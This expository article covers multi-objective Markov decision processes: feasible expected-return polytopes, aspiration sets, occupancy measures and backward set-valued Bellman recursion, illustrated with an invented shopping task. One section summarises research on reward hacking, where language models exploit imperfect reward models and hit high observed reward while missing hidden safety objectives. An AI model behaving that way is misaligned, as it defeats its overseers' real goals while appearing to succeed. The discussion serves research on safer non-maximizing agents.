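# Feasible expected-return sets in multi-objective Markov decision processes, and how to place aspiration sets inside them

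## Goals stated as a set of acceptable average outcomes

Multi-objective planning deals with sequences of decisions whose results take more than one number to describe. A delivery robot, for example, uses both time and battery charge. Because chance affects these results, planners mostly reason about averages. The combinations of averages that an agent can achieve in a given task make up the feasible set. A user can state a goal as an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of averages. The agent then has to find a way of acting whose averages lie in both sets.

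### States, metrics and policies

The usual model for such tasks is the finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability T(s,a)(s′) that the action leads to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The task begins in an initial state s₀ and ends when the agent reaches a terminal state. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) also assumes that the process is acyclic, meaning that the agent never returns to a state it has left. For tasks with a deadline this is in principle a mild restriction, because the state can include the time, so that the market at noon and the market at one o'clock are different states.

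Textbook versions attach one number, the reward, to every step. The multi-objective version attaches a vector. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the standard form, in which rewards add up over time with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Dima and colleagues do without the discount. They write f(s,a,s′) for the vector by which the tracked quantities change in one step, and add these vectors up over the whole task:

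τ = Σₜ f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, sₜ).

The vector τ is the return, which the source paper calls the Total. Its components are the evaluation metrics, such as apples bought and euros spent. A metric is something the agent keeps track of, and the definition doesn't imply that more of it is better.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a pure policy, fixes one action for each state. Dima and colleagues also let the agent keep a finite memory and choose at random. At each step, the policy turns the current state and memory into a probability distribution over pairs of an action and a new memory. Memory lets the agent keep track of its current target from step to step. Randomness makes it possible to reach averages that no pure policy attains. If the only two options yield 0 and 10 apples, an average of 4 requires choosing the second option with probability 0.4. In general,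 as Mertens and colleagues note, pure policies attain the corner points of the feasible set, and random policies attain the points between them.

The expected future return of a policy π from state s, V^π(s), is the probability-weighted average of the return vectors it could produce. The feasible set V(s) contains these expected returns for all policies, including those that use memory or randomize. Q(s,a) is the corresponding set for an agent that has chosen action a in state s. Both sets are convex polytopes, which are bounded shapes with flat sides and finitely many corners.

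An aspiration set, in the definition that Dima and colleagues use, is a convex polytope E₀ of expected returns that the user considers acceptable. A policy fulfils the aspiration if V^π(s₀) lies in E₀, and such a policy exists exactly when E₀ and V(s₀) have a point in common. Their example is an order for ten oranges and/or apples at no more than one euro per item. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the set is

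{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}.

Seven apples and three oranges for eight euros belong to the set. Eleven fruits for six euros do not, even though that is more fruit for less money. The user accepts any mix of fruit and, apart from the price limit, has not specified how to trade fruit against money. Strictly, the cost c also needs the constraint c ≥ 0, since the set is otherwise unbounded.

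### What "in expectation" promises

The condition applies only to averages. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, buys twenty apples for twenty euros on heads, and buys nothing on tails. Its expected return is ten apples and ten euros spent, so it fulfils the order for ten fruits even though no single trip brings home ten. The price limit likewise applies to average spending relative to the average number of fruits, so the agent can buy a two-euro apple if cheaper ones offset the extra cost.

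How much this matters depends on how often the task recurs. A household that sends the agent out every week and has a cool cellar may not mind an uneven supply. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, and cares about average power consumption, throughput and latency, with a patient who undergoes a treatment once and has no use for the average patient's outcome. The "scalarised expected returns" criterion averages the return vectors first and then applies a utility function, which turns a vector into a score. The "expected scalarised returns" criterion scores every run and then averages the scores. The two agree when the score is a weighted sum of the metrics and can disagree otherwise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy has expected returns 50% higher than another's on both objectives,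 yet every episode under it scores zero. An aspiration set corresponds to a score of 1 inside the set and 0 outside, applied to the average vector. It therefore falls under scalarised expected returns and has the same weakness, since a policy can meet it on average even if every run falls outside the set.

Planners accept this weakness partly because expected returns are easier to compute. The expected return from a state is the average, over actions and next states, of the immediate change plus the expected return from the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm work through a task one state at a time. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear score of whole runs does not split into a present and a future part, so the equation no longer holds and many standard methods cannot be used.

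The framework still allows some control over single runs. Dima and colleagues point out that a metric can indicate whether an event occurs, by staying at zero until the task ends and then taking the value 1 if the final state is of a certain kind. The expected value of such a metric is the probability of the event. If k events are desirable and should each happen with probability at least α, and d − k others are undesirable and should each have probability at most β, the aspiration set is [α,1]^k × [0,β]^(d−k). A user could then require that 95 per cent of trips end with between eight and twelve fruits, provided that each state includes the fruit count, which multiplies the number of states. Dima and colleagues also suggest a secondary criterion, which is to prefer, among the actions that fulfil the aspiration, those that keep the variance of the return low. Neither method guarantees the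 outcome of any particular trip, and the whole framework depends on the model's transition probabilities being correct.

### Why use a set instead of a maximum

Most planning and reinforcement learning methods look for the policy with the highest expected total of a single reward. One objection is that this single reward may not exist. Dima and colleagues observe that many tasks involve several aspects of the world with no obvious way to combine them into one reward, and that human preferences are hard to learn and to combine across stakeholders.

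In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give three definitions of a task, one of which is a set of acceptable behaviours. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can express many such tasks but not all. For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between 0 and 10 apples, and the goal is an average of exactly 5, which only a fair coin toss achieves. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal must value both options equally, so "always 0" and "always 10" are optimal too, and no reward singles out the acceptable policy. An aspiration set can state this goal as the point 5. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive the exact conditions under which a scalar Markov reward can express a multi-objective problem, and find that it cannot express most of them. These results concern what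 a reward can express exactly, and a rough reward may still work well enough in practice. Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward whenever one exists.

The other complaint is that when the reward is wrong, a maximizing agent may collect a great deal of it by means nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. For example, when developers train a language model on human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's judgements, and the language model learns to exploit the places where the fit is poor. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models show this behaviour even without training on the task, systematically achieving high observed reward while falling short on safety objectives hidden from them. The study suggests that the cause is optimizing a stand-in for the real goal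 with a capable model, more than any particular training choice.

Such findings motivate SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing agents that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The work of Dima and colleagues is part of this project. SatisfIA proposes giving agents goals that require certain variables to fall within desirable ranges. In the project's example, a powerful system in charge of the climate should keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximizing a complicated function of temperature and GDP. Many policies will usually meet such a goal, so the agent can pick one that looks safe on other grounds.

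SatisfIA's argument is plausible but has a gap. It appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Read literally, the law also applies to a target range, since an agent told to bring ten fruits can bring ten rotten ones. A range does remove the incentive to push a metric as far as possible, which should help most where extreme values cause the harm. It helps less where the user has forgotten to track something that matters. The evidence on reward hacking shows that the problem is real, but does not test whether target ranges reduce it.

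### "At least this much" and "within this set"

Satisficing, a familiar way to soften maximization, means accepting any option that reaches a given level. With a single metric, this is also an aspiration, namely the interval from the required level e to the highest feasible value, so the maximizing policy still fulfills it. SatisfIA rejects satisficing for a related reason: the satisficer still has an objective function of which more is better, and merely stops early. If the upper end of the interval lies below the maximum, the maximizing policy no longer fulfills the aspiration. For example, "between nine and eleven apples" excludes a thousand, which "at least ten" would permit.

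With several metrics, a one-sided goal is a list of separate limits, such as a maximum path length and a maximum risk. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, call these orthant constraints and note that earlier methods for constrained reinforcement learning could handle only these. Their algorithm accepts any convex target set. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to keep its path short and its chance of hitting a rock low while also spreading its visits almost evenly over the grid. To meet the last requirement, the vector of visit frequencies must stay close to a single point, which a list of one-sided limits on separate quantities can't express naturally.

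Miryoosefi and colleagues let the agent learn from experience, and they guarantee a bound on how far the expected result can be from the target set after a given number of rounds. Dima and colleagues assume a known model and aim for exact fulfilment after a fixed amount of computation. A difference that matters more for safety is that the 2019 algorithm returns a mixed policy, which draws one ordinary policy at random before the first step and follows it to the end of the episode, like the shopper who tosses a coin to choose between twenty apples and none. An upper limit on the average therefore doesn't by itself keep an agent away from extremes. Whether the agent avoids them depends on which of the policies that meet the target it uses, and so on how it passes its target from one step to the next.

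Other non-maximizing designs state their goals differently. Quantilizers choose at random from the top few per cent of actions in some base distribution, and decision transformers aim for a particular value of a scalar return. Active inference agents try to bring about a probability distribution of observations. Dima and colleagues consider goals about one number too restrictive for many uses and arbitrary distributions too broad to study well; convex sets of average vectors lie in between.

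### Hulls, facets and sums

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Convexity is a natural requirement for a goal about averages, because tossing a coin between two acceptable policies gives an average on the segment between their expected returns, and a convex aspiration set contains that whole segment. The goal "an average of either zero or ten apples" is not convex, since tossing a fair coin between a policy that averages zero and one that averages ten gives an average of five, which is not acceptable.

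The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. If four nails stand in a board at (0,0), (4,0), (0,4) and (1,1), a rubber band stretched around them forms a triangle with the nail at (1,1) inside. The convex hull is this triangle, including its interior. Its vertices are the three corners, and its facets are the flat pieces of its boundary, here the three sides. In three dimensions, the facets of a cube are its six faces. The triangle can be described by its vertices or by one inequality for each facet: x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 4.

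The Minkowski sum of two sets consists of all points formed by adding a point of one to a point of the other. Adding the segment from (0,0) to (2,0) to the triangle amounts to sliding the triangle two units to the right and keeping everything it passes over, which gives a shape with corners at (0,0), (6,0), (2,4) and (0,4). Minkowski sums arise here because actions can have random outcomes. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the agent can plan for any feasible future in each state, so the possible averages form the Minkowski sum of the two feasible sets, each scaled by one half.

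### A shopping trip

A small invented task, modelled on the project's apple-shopping example, is enough to try all of this out. An agent starts at home and records two metrics, apples bought and euros spent, in that order.

| State | Action | Change in (apples, euros) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | (0, 0) | the task ends |
| Home | walk | (0, 0) | the agent reaches the market |
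| Home | take the bus | (0, 1) | the market with probability 1/2; otherwise the task ends |
| Market | leave | (0, 0) | the task ends |
| Market | buy a small pack | (3, 1) | the task ends |
| Market | buy a large pack | (6, 4) | the task ends |

The only randomness comes from the bus and the agent's own coin tosses. The agent owes the fare whether or not the bus reaches the market, so it can spend one euro on a trip and get no apples.

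## Why the reachable expected returns form a polytope

The agent in the shopping task has three actions at home and three at the market, so it has nine pure policies. If it takes the bus and plans to buy a large pack, for example, it always pays the one-euro fare, and half the time it also gets six apples for another four euros. On average, it gets three apples and spends three euros. The other expected returns follow in the same way:

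| At home | At the market: leave | At the market: small pack | At the market: large pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| walk | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| take the bus | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) |

These six returns are all different. An agent that can also randomize has infinitely many policies, and their expected returns fill a pentagon with corners (0,0), (3,1), (6,4), (3,3) and (0,1). Its area is 7.5, and the remaining return, (1.5, 1.5), lies inside it. The pentagon consists of the points (a, e), with a for apples and e for euros, that satisfy a ≥ 0, e ≥ a/3, e ≥ a − 2, e ≤ 1 + 2a/3 and e ≤ 2 + a/3.

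Mixing the nine pure policies produces every point of the pentagon. Even policies that use memory and randomize at every step cannot reach a point outside it, though this is less obvious. The standard proof counts how often the agent takes each action, because these counts obey linear equations.

### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy gives the expected number of times x(s,a) that the agent takes action a in state s, for every s and a. In an acyclic process the agent enters each state at most once, so x(s,a) is the probability that it ever takes a in s.

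Whenever the agent enters a non-terminal state, it takes exactly one action. The expected number of actions taken in a state therefore equals the expected number of arrivals:

Σₐ x(s,a) = [s = s₀] + Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) T(s′,a′)(s), with all x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The bracket is 1 for the initial state and 0 for every other state. These flow constraints hold for every policy, including those with memory, because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the shopping task, with each action's name standing for its count, they are

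stay + walk + bus = 1,

small + large + leave = walk + bus/2.

The converse also holds: any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow constraints are the occupancy measure of some policy. To find one, divide each count by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b).

Where the total is zero, the agent never enters the state, so the policy can choose any action there. This policy is memoryless because its action probabilities depend only on the current state. To check that it reproduces x, we can list the states in an order in which every step leads forward. The agent always starts in s₀, and the visits to each later state are determined by the visits to earlier states and the action ratios there. Only one set of counts is therefore compatible with both the ratios and the constraints. Both x and the policy's occupancy measure satisfy the constraints and have these ratios, so they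 are equal.

### Memory changes the trips but not the averages

It follows that for every policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at home. On heads it walks to the market and buys a small pack. On tails it takes the bus and, if it reaches the market, buys a large pack. This policy requires memory, because the state "market" does not record how the agent got there. The counts are walk = 1/2, bus = 1/2, small = 1/2 and large = 1/4. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives a memoryless policy that tosses the same coin at home but, at the market, buys a small pack with probability 2/3 and a large one with probability 1/3, however the agent got there.

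Both policies average three apples and two euros, but the agent spends five euros on a quarter of its trips with memory and on only one trip in twelve without it.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the equivalence for processes with infinitely many states and actions, with or without discounting, provided that the occupancy measure meets a finiteness condition. They also warn that policies with equal occupancy can behave differently. In their example, an agent in a single state repeats one action n times and then stops. With n = 3 and no discount, the matching memoryless policy continues with probability 3/4 at every step, so it also repeats the action three times on average, but a single run can be any length.

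Laroche and colleagues knew of no formal proof even for the finite discounted case, which they had found stated in unpublished lecture notes. But *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces a proof of the idea to a 1988 paper by Borkar, who worked with countable state spaces, and notes that his argument also covers more general ones.

### From visit counts to returns

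Let r(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) f(s,a,s′) be the average change in the metrics when the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is then

V^π(s₀) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a).

This is a linear function of the counts. In the shopping task, it gives

apples = 3·small + 6·large,

euros = bus + small + 4·large.

The possible occupancy measures are the solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities. In an acyclic process each count is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the set of solutions is bounded and is therefore a polytope. Let v₁, …, vₘ be its vertices. Every occupancy measure is a weighted average Σ λᵢvᵢ, with non-negative weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Let R be the linear map from counts to returns. Then R(Σ λᵢvᵢ) = Σ λᵢR(vᵢ), so the feasible set is the convex hull of the finitely many points R(v₁), …, R(vₘ), which is also a polytope.

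The same argument works from any other starting state. Fixing the first action only adds a linear equation, so Q(s,a) is also a polytope. The next section shows how to compute these sets by working backwards from the end of the task, without using visit counts.

### Why the corners come from pure policies

We still need to show that each vertex vᵢ belongs to a pure policy. If a memoryless policy randomizes in a reachable state, it chooses some action a there with probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Since the agent enters that state at most once, drawing the action before the start gives the same averages as drawing it on arrival. The policy's occupancy measure is therefore α times that of a policy that always takes a in that state, plus 1 − α times that of a policy that never does. These two occupancy measures are different, so their weighted average lies strictly between two other points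 of the polytope and cannot be a vertex.

Conversely, every pure policy gives a vertex. The actions it does not choose have a count of zero. If its occupancy measure were a weighted average of two others, those actions would have zero counts in both, since counts can't be negative. Both would then correspond to the same actions in every state the agent enters, so they would be equal.

Vertices of the set of occupancy measures do not always map to vertices of the set of expected returns. The nine pure policies of the shopping task give only seven different occupancy measures, because an agent that stays at home never uses its plan for the market. These seven vertices give six returns, since staying at home and walking to the market to buy nothing both yield (0,0). Five of the six returns are corners of the pentagon. The sixth, (1.5, 1.5), lies inside the pentagon, although it comes from a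 pure policy whose occupancy measure is a vertex.

Each side of the pentagon also joins the returns of two pure policies that differ in a single state. Moving from (3,1) to (6,4) changes the small pack to a large one, and moving from (6,4) to (3,3) changes walking to taking the bus. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that this property holds "almost surely" for discounted processes, meaning that exceptions require an exact coincidence among the rewards and transition probabilities. Algorithms for the Pareto front use the property to move from one corner to the next.

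### What randomization adds

An agent restricted to pure policies can reach only the six returns in the table, so its feasible set is not convex, and maximizing a weighted sum of the metrics can miss good policies. Suppose that three pure policies return (0,2), (0.9,0.9) and (2,0), and that more of both metrics is better. No pure policy beats the middle one on both metrics, yet no weighted sum selects it. With weights w and 1 − w, it scores 0.9, while at least one of the others scores 1 or more. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this failure for deterministic policies. Randomization removes the difficulty, because a fair coin toss between the two outer policies averages (1,1), which is better than (0.9,0.9) on both metrics.

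By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points in the set. With two metrics, an agent can therefore reach any feasible expected return by drawing one of at most three pure policies before it sets out. It can reach (3,2) by randomizing between two policies, walking to buy a small pack and taking the bus to buy a large one. Reaching (1, 0.5) takes three, because that point does not lie on a segment between any two returns in the table. The agent can stay at home with probability 1/2, walk and buy a small pack with probability 1/3, and take the bus but buy nothing with probability 1/6.

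### Many policies for one return

If the agent can reach every state, the dimension of the occupancy polytope is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states. The shopping task has three actions at home and three at the market, which gives six counts and two flow equations, so its occupancy polytope has dimension 4. Fixing the expected numbers of apples and euros adds two more equations, so each interior point of the pentagon is the expected return of a two-dimensional family of occupancy measures.

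For the return (3,2), this family is a triangle, and each of its corners is the occupancy measure of a memoryless policy:

- The agent walks or takes the bus with equal probability, and at the market buys a small pack with probability 2/3 and a large one otherwise. This is the memoryless policy found earlier.
- It always walks, and then buys a large pack or leaves with equal probability.
- It stays at home or walks with equal probability, and always buys a large pack if it walks.

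The agent comes home without apples a quarter of the time under the first policy and half the time under the other two. Every weighted average of the three occupancy measures also gives the expected return (3,2).

The agent has less freedom on the boundary. To average three apples for one euro, it must walk and buy a small pack, so only one occupancy measure yields (3,1). The same is true of (6,4), (3,3) and (0,1). A segment of occupancy measures yields (0,0), because the agent can mix staying at home and walking without buying anything in any proportion.

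The difference is much greater in larger tasks. With a hundred reachable states and five actions in each, the occupancy polytope has 400 dimensions. Two metrics constrain at most two of these, so the occupancy measures that share a typical expected return form a set of at least 398 dimensions. Policies with memory add more ways to produce each of these measures.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), which uses volumes in the occupancy polytope to apply voting rules to policies, describes how this freedom varies for a single metric. For an occupancy measure drawn uniformly from the polytope, the probability density of the expected return rises to a single peak and then falls. Very high and very low expected returns therefore tend to leave the agent less choice than those near the peak. A later section uses the dimension count to decide where in the feasible set to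 place a target.

### Discounts and deadlines

The proof used the fact that an acyclic process ends before the agent can return to a state. Discounting has a similar effect in processes with loops. If x(s,a) counts a visit at time t as γᵗ, with γ below 1, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the flow constraints become

Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) T(s′,a′)(s).

The counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the polytope is bounded, and the action ratios again recover a policy. The ratios depend on γ. In the single-state example of Laroche and colleagues, the memoryless policy that matches three repetitions continues with probability 0.75 without discounting, but about 0.79 with γ = 0.9.

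Li and colleagues prove that the feasible set of a finite discounted process is a closed polytope with pure policies at its vertices. They assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The argument from flow constraints doesn't need this assumption, because if the agent never enters some state, the only effect is that several policies share an occupancy measure, as in the example of the agent that stays at home.

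With a deadline after H steps, the counts need a time index. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) uses q_h(s,a) for the probability of taking action a in state s at step h, and requires the arrivals at each step to match the departures from the step before. The ratios then give a policy that can depend on the time as well as the state, which some expected returns require. Suppose an agent has two days. On each day it can wait and earn one euro, or pick the only apple and finish. Waiting on the first day and picking on the second yields one apple and one euro. If the agent can't tell the days apart and waits with probability q each time, it averages 1 − q² apples and q + q² euros. It gets the apple for certain only if q = 0, when it earns nothing, and its possible averages form a curve rather than a convex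 set. If the state includes the day, the possible averages form a polytope again.

### Tasks that end at a random time

Many tasks have no fixed deadline but end sooner or later. A process is absorbing if the expected time until it ends is finite under every policy. Discounted processes are a special case because one can treat the discount as a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*).

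In an absorbing process, the flow constraints can have solutions that no policy produces. If two states lead only to each other and the agent can't reach them from the start, any amount of flow circling between them satisfies the constraints. In a finite model, deleting the unreachable states is enough for the polytope result to hold.

With infinitely many states there can be infinitely many pure policies, and the feasible set may have infinitely many corners. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, show that if the process is uniformly absorbing, every policy's expected return can still be matched exactly by a mixture of at most d + 1 pure policies. Uniformly absorbing means that the expected time remaining after step n shrinks to zero at a common rate for all policies as n grows. They believe this result is new even for a single reward. They also characterize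 the smallest number of pure policies that a given return requires. Each occupancy measure with that return lies in a smallest face of the set of all occupancy measures, and the number needed is one more than the lowest dimension among these faces.

The set of reachable expected returns may not be a polytope if some policy might never end the task. Suppose an agent can repeatedly choose to pick one more apple or stop. Stopping at once gives zero apples, and always picking has no finite return. By continuing with a suitable probability, the agent can average any number of apples from zero upwards. The set of finite expected returns is therefore an unbounded half-line, and the one pure policy with a finite return gives only its endpoint. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that every extreme point among the finite occupancy measures still comes from a pure policy, but the apple example shows that these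 extreme points may no longer generate the whole set. Laroche and colleagues show that if a policy's occupancy measure is infinite, there may be no memoryless policy with the same measure. They also show that, in the undiscounted case, if every pure policy has a finite occupancy measure, so does every other policy, so it is enough to check the pure ones.

### Tasks that never end

For a process that runs forever without discounting, planners usually consider the average reward per step. The occupancy measure then gives the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends on each action in each state. These fractions add up to 1, and the flow into each state equals the flow out of it, with no term for the starting state.

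Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding results for finite processes. Every vertex of the occupancy polytope belongs to a pure policy, adjacent vertices differ in one state, and the feasible set is the linear image of the polytope. Since the agent keeps returning to the same states, mixing two neighbouring policies requires a correction. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the fractions of time that the agent spends, under each policy, in the one state where they differ. To give the first policy's occupancy measure a weight of b, the agent must follow that policy after a fraction

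α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

of its visits to that state. If the first policy brings it back after two steps on average and the second after four, an equal split requires α = 2/3, because each choice of the second policy lasts twice as long.

Luo and Pappas assume that the process is unichain, meaning that under every memoryless policy the agent ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. Without this assumption, memory can matter. For example, an agent that starts in one of two rooms might be able to stay or switch at every step. It can spend half its time in each room on average, with no switching in the long run, by tossing a coin at the start and settling in one room for good. A memoryless policy can't do this, because the agent would either always settle in the same room or keep switching forever. Luo and Pappas show that even without the unichain assumption, the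 long-run frequencies that all policies can produce form the convex hull of those from pure policies. However, memoryless policies no longer reach every point in it.

One of their statements is too strong if read literally. They define the long-run average as the limit superior, roughly the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, and state that the polytope is exactly the set of vectors achievable when all policies are allowed. With a single state and two actions that cost (1,0) and (0,1), the polytope is the segment between those two points. But an agent that alternates between the actions in blocks of rapidly growing length repeatedly pushes each running average close to 1, so its long-run average under this definition is (1,1), which is outside the segment. This doesn't matter for minimizing costs, because such a policy only does worse. For an aspiration set, where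 a higher value may be acceptable, the claim must be restricted to policies whose running averages converge.

### When a metric does not add up over steps

All of these results assume that a metric is a sum of amounts that depend only on the current step. In the main example of *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025), a commuter wants to reach work within 40 time units with a probability above 90 per cent, and in under 27 time units on average. A strike may delay the train. No pure policy meets both requirements, but the commuter can meet them by choosing at random between always trying the train and trying it twice before cycling. The second plan requires memory, since the state does not record how often the commuter has tried. If the state also recorded the time elapsed, punctuality would be an ordinary 0-or-1 metric, and a memoryless policy would suffice.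 Kalagarla and colleagues use the same method for instructions written in a formal logic, adding to each state a record of how much of the instruction the agent has carried out.

Main and Randour also consider metrics that are arbitrary functions of the whole run. They show that if every policy has a finite expected return, then any expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of at most d + 1 pure policies, which may use memory. The feasible set is therefore still convex, and pure policies still attain its extreme points, but it need not be a polytope.

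Two different discount factors can give the feasible set infinitely many corners. Suppose an agent can work or rest at every step, and each step of work adds a reward of 1 to two metrics, one discounted with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.9. Resting for n steps and then working forever gives the return (2·0.5ⁿ, 10·0.9ⁿ). For each n, this plan is the unique best choice under some weighting that is negative on the first metric and positive on the second, so each of these points is a corner. A finite list of corners or inequalities can therefore only approximate the feasible set.

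## Computing the feasible set backwards from the end of the task

The shopping task has only nine pure policies, so a planner can list the return of each. A process with a hundred states and five actions in each state has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, which is too many to list. But what the agent can still achieve from a state depends only on the immediate changes and on what it can achieve from the states that may come next. A planner can therefore start at the terminal states and work backwards, computing the feasible set for one state at a time.

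### The Bellman equations for sets

Nothing more can happen in a terminal state, so its feasible set contains only the zero vector. For every other state, Dima and colleagues use two equations, which amount to

Q(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + V(s′)),

V(s) = conv ⋃ₐ Q(s,a).

To find Q(s,a), the planner shifts the feasible set of each possible next state by the immediate change, scales it by the probability of reaching that state, and takes the Minkowski sum of the results. V(s) is the convex hull of the union of the sets Q(s,a) over all actions a. This hull replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation for a single reward.

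To prove the equation for Q(s,a), suppose the agent has taken action a and arrived in s′. It then follows some policy from s′, so its expected future return lies in V(s′). Every feasible return therefore belongs to the Minkowski sum. Conversely, given one point from each V(s′), the agent can wait to see which state it reaches and then follow a policy that attains the point for that state. Every point of the Minkowski sum is therefore feasible. The agent may have to remember which state it entered, because two of these policies can require different actions in the same later state.

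The equation for V(s) follows similarly. If the agent chooses action a with probability p(a), its expected return is an average of points from the sets Q(s,a), weighted by p(a), so it lies in their hull. Conversely, every point of the hull is a weighted average of finitely many points from these sets. The agent can attain this average by drawing one of the points with probability equal to its weight, taking the action whose set contains that point, and continuing with a policy that attains it.

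In an acyclic process, a planner can list the states so that every transition leads to a later state, then work through the list in reverse. It then has the sets for all possible next states before it reaches a given state, so it handles each state only once. Minkowski sums of polytopes and convex hulls of finitely many polytopes are again polytopes, so the feasible sets are polytopes, in agreement with the earlier result from occupancy measures.

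### The shopping trip in reverse

All three actions at the market end the task, so their feasible sets are the single points (0,0), (3,1) and (6,4). V(market) is the triangle with these corners. Walking to the market changes nothing, so Q(home, walk) is the same triangle. The bus costs one euro and reaches the market half the time, which gives

Q(home, bus) = ½ · ((0,1) + V(market)) + ½ · {(0,1)} = (0,1) + ½ · V(market).

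This is a triangle half as wide and half as high as V(market), moved up by one euro.

| Action at home | Corners of its feasible set |
|---|---|
| stay | (0, 0) |
| walk | (0, 0), (3, 1), (6, 4) |
| take the bus | (0, 1), (1.5, 1.5), (3, 3) |

The hull of all these points is the pentagon found earlier.

The two triangles do not overlap, and their areas of 3 and 0.75 add up to half the pentagon's 7.5. The agent can reach the other half only by randomizing between actions at home. For example, no single action at home allows an average of four apples and three euros, but the agent can achieve it by walking with probability 1/2, taking the bus with probability 1/3, staying at home otherwise, and always buying a large pack at the market.

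Suppose that when the bus misses the market, it stops at a farm, where the agent can buy four apples for one euro or leave. Chance then leads to one of two states that both offer a choice. V(farm) is the segment from (0,0) to (4,1), and Q(home, bus) becomes (0,1) + ½ · V(market) + ½ · V(farm). Pairing the three corners of V(market) with the two endpoints of V(farm) gives six points. Five are corners of the new set: (0,1), (2,1.5), (3.5,2), (5,3.5) and (3,3). The sixth, (1.5,1.5), comes from buying a small pack at the market and nothing at the farm, and lies inside the set.

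### Corners or inequalities

The backward recursion is easier when each polytope is stored as a list of corners rather than a list of inequalities. To form a convex hull, the planner joins the lists and deletes the points that are no longer corners. To form a Minkowski sum, it adds the corners in all combinations and deletes the sums that are not corners. Inequalities are more convenient for comparing the result with a goal, because a point is feasible if it satisfies all of them, and combining the two lists of inequalities gives the intersection with an aspiration set.

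Converting between a polytope's list of corners and its list of facets can take a long time because one list can be much longer than the other. Fukuda and Weibel (2005), in *On f-vectors of Minkowski additions of convex polytopes*, give the example of d perpendicular segments, whose Minkowski sum is a cube with 2^d corners but only 2d facets. If an agent visits twenty shops and decides in each whether to buy one item, and each item counts toward a different metric, its feasible set is of this kind, with 1,048,576 corners but only 40 inequalities needed to describe it.

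### How the number of corners grows

With two metrics, a planner can add two polygons by sorting their edges by direction and laying them end to end. The sum of polygons with n and m corners therefore has at most n + m corners, as *The maximum number of faces of the Minkowski sum of two convex polytopes* (2011) notes. In the farm example, this bound is 3 + 2 = 5.

The number of corners can grow much faster with three metrics than with two. Fukuda and Weibel show that a sum of polytopes can have as many corners as the product of their corner counts, provided that there are at least three metrics and fewer polytopes than metrics. If an action has two possible next states whose feasible sets have 100 corners each, the result has at most 200 corners with two metrics but can have 10,000 with three. For larger numbers of next states, the product greatly overestimates the maximum. *Maximal f-vectors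 of Minkowski sums of large numbers of polytopes* (2010) gives a bound of order (rn)^(d−1) for r polytopes with n corners each in d dimensions. With three metrics and ten next states whose feasible sets have 100 corners each, (rn)^(d−1) is a million, while the product is 10²⁰.

These bounds cover a single step, and the recursion repeats the operations at every state. Even with two metrics, an action's set can have as many corners as the sets of its possible next states combined, and V(s) can have as many as the sets of all the actions combined. V(s) therefore has at most as many corners as there are routes from s to the end of the task, and the number of routes can double with every step. The true number of corners is usually much smaller, because many of the candidate points coincide or fall inside the hull. But *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska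 and colleagues, 2008) describes processes with n states and two objectives whose Pareto front has n^Ω(log n) corners, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. The Pareto front is the part of the boundary where neither objective can improve without the other getting worse, so the whole feasible set has at least as many corners, and no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time.

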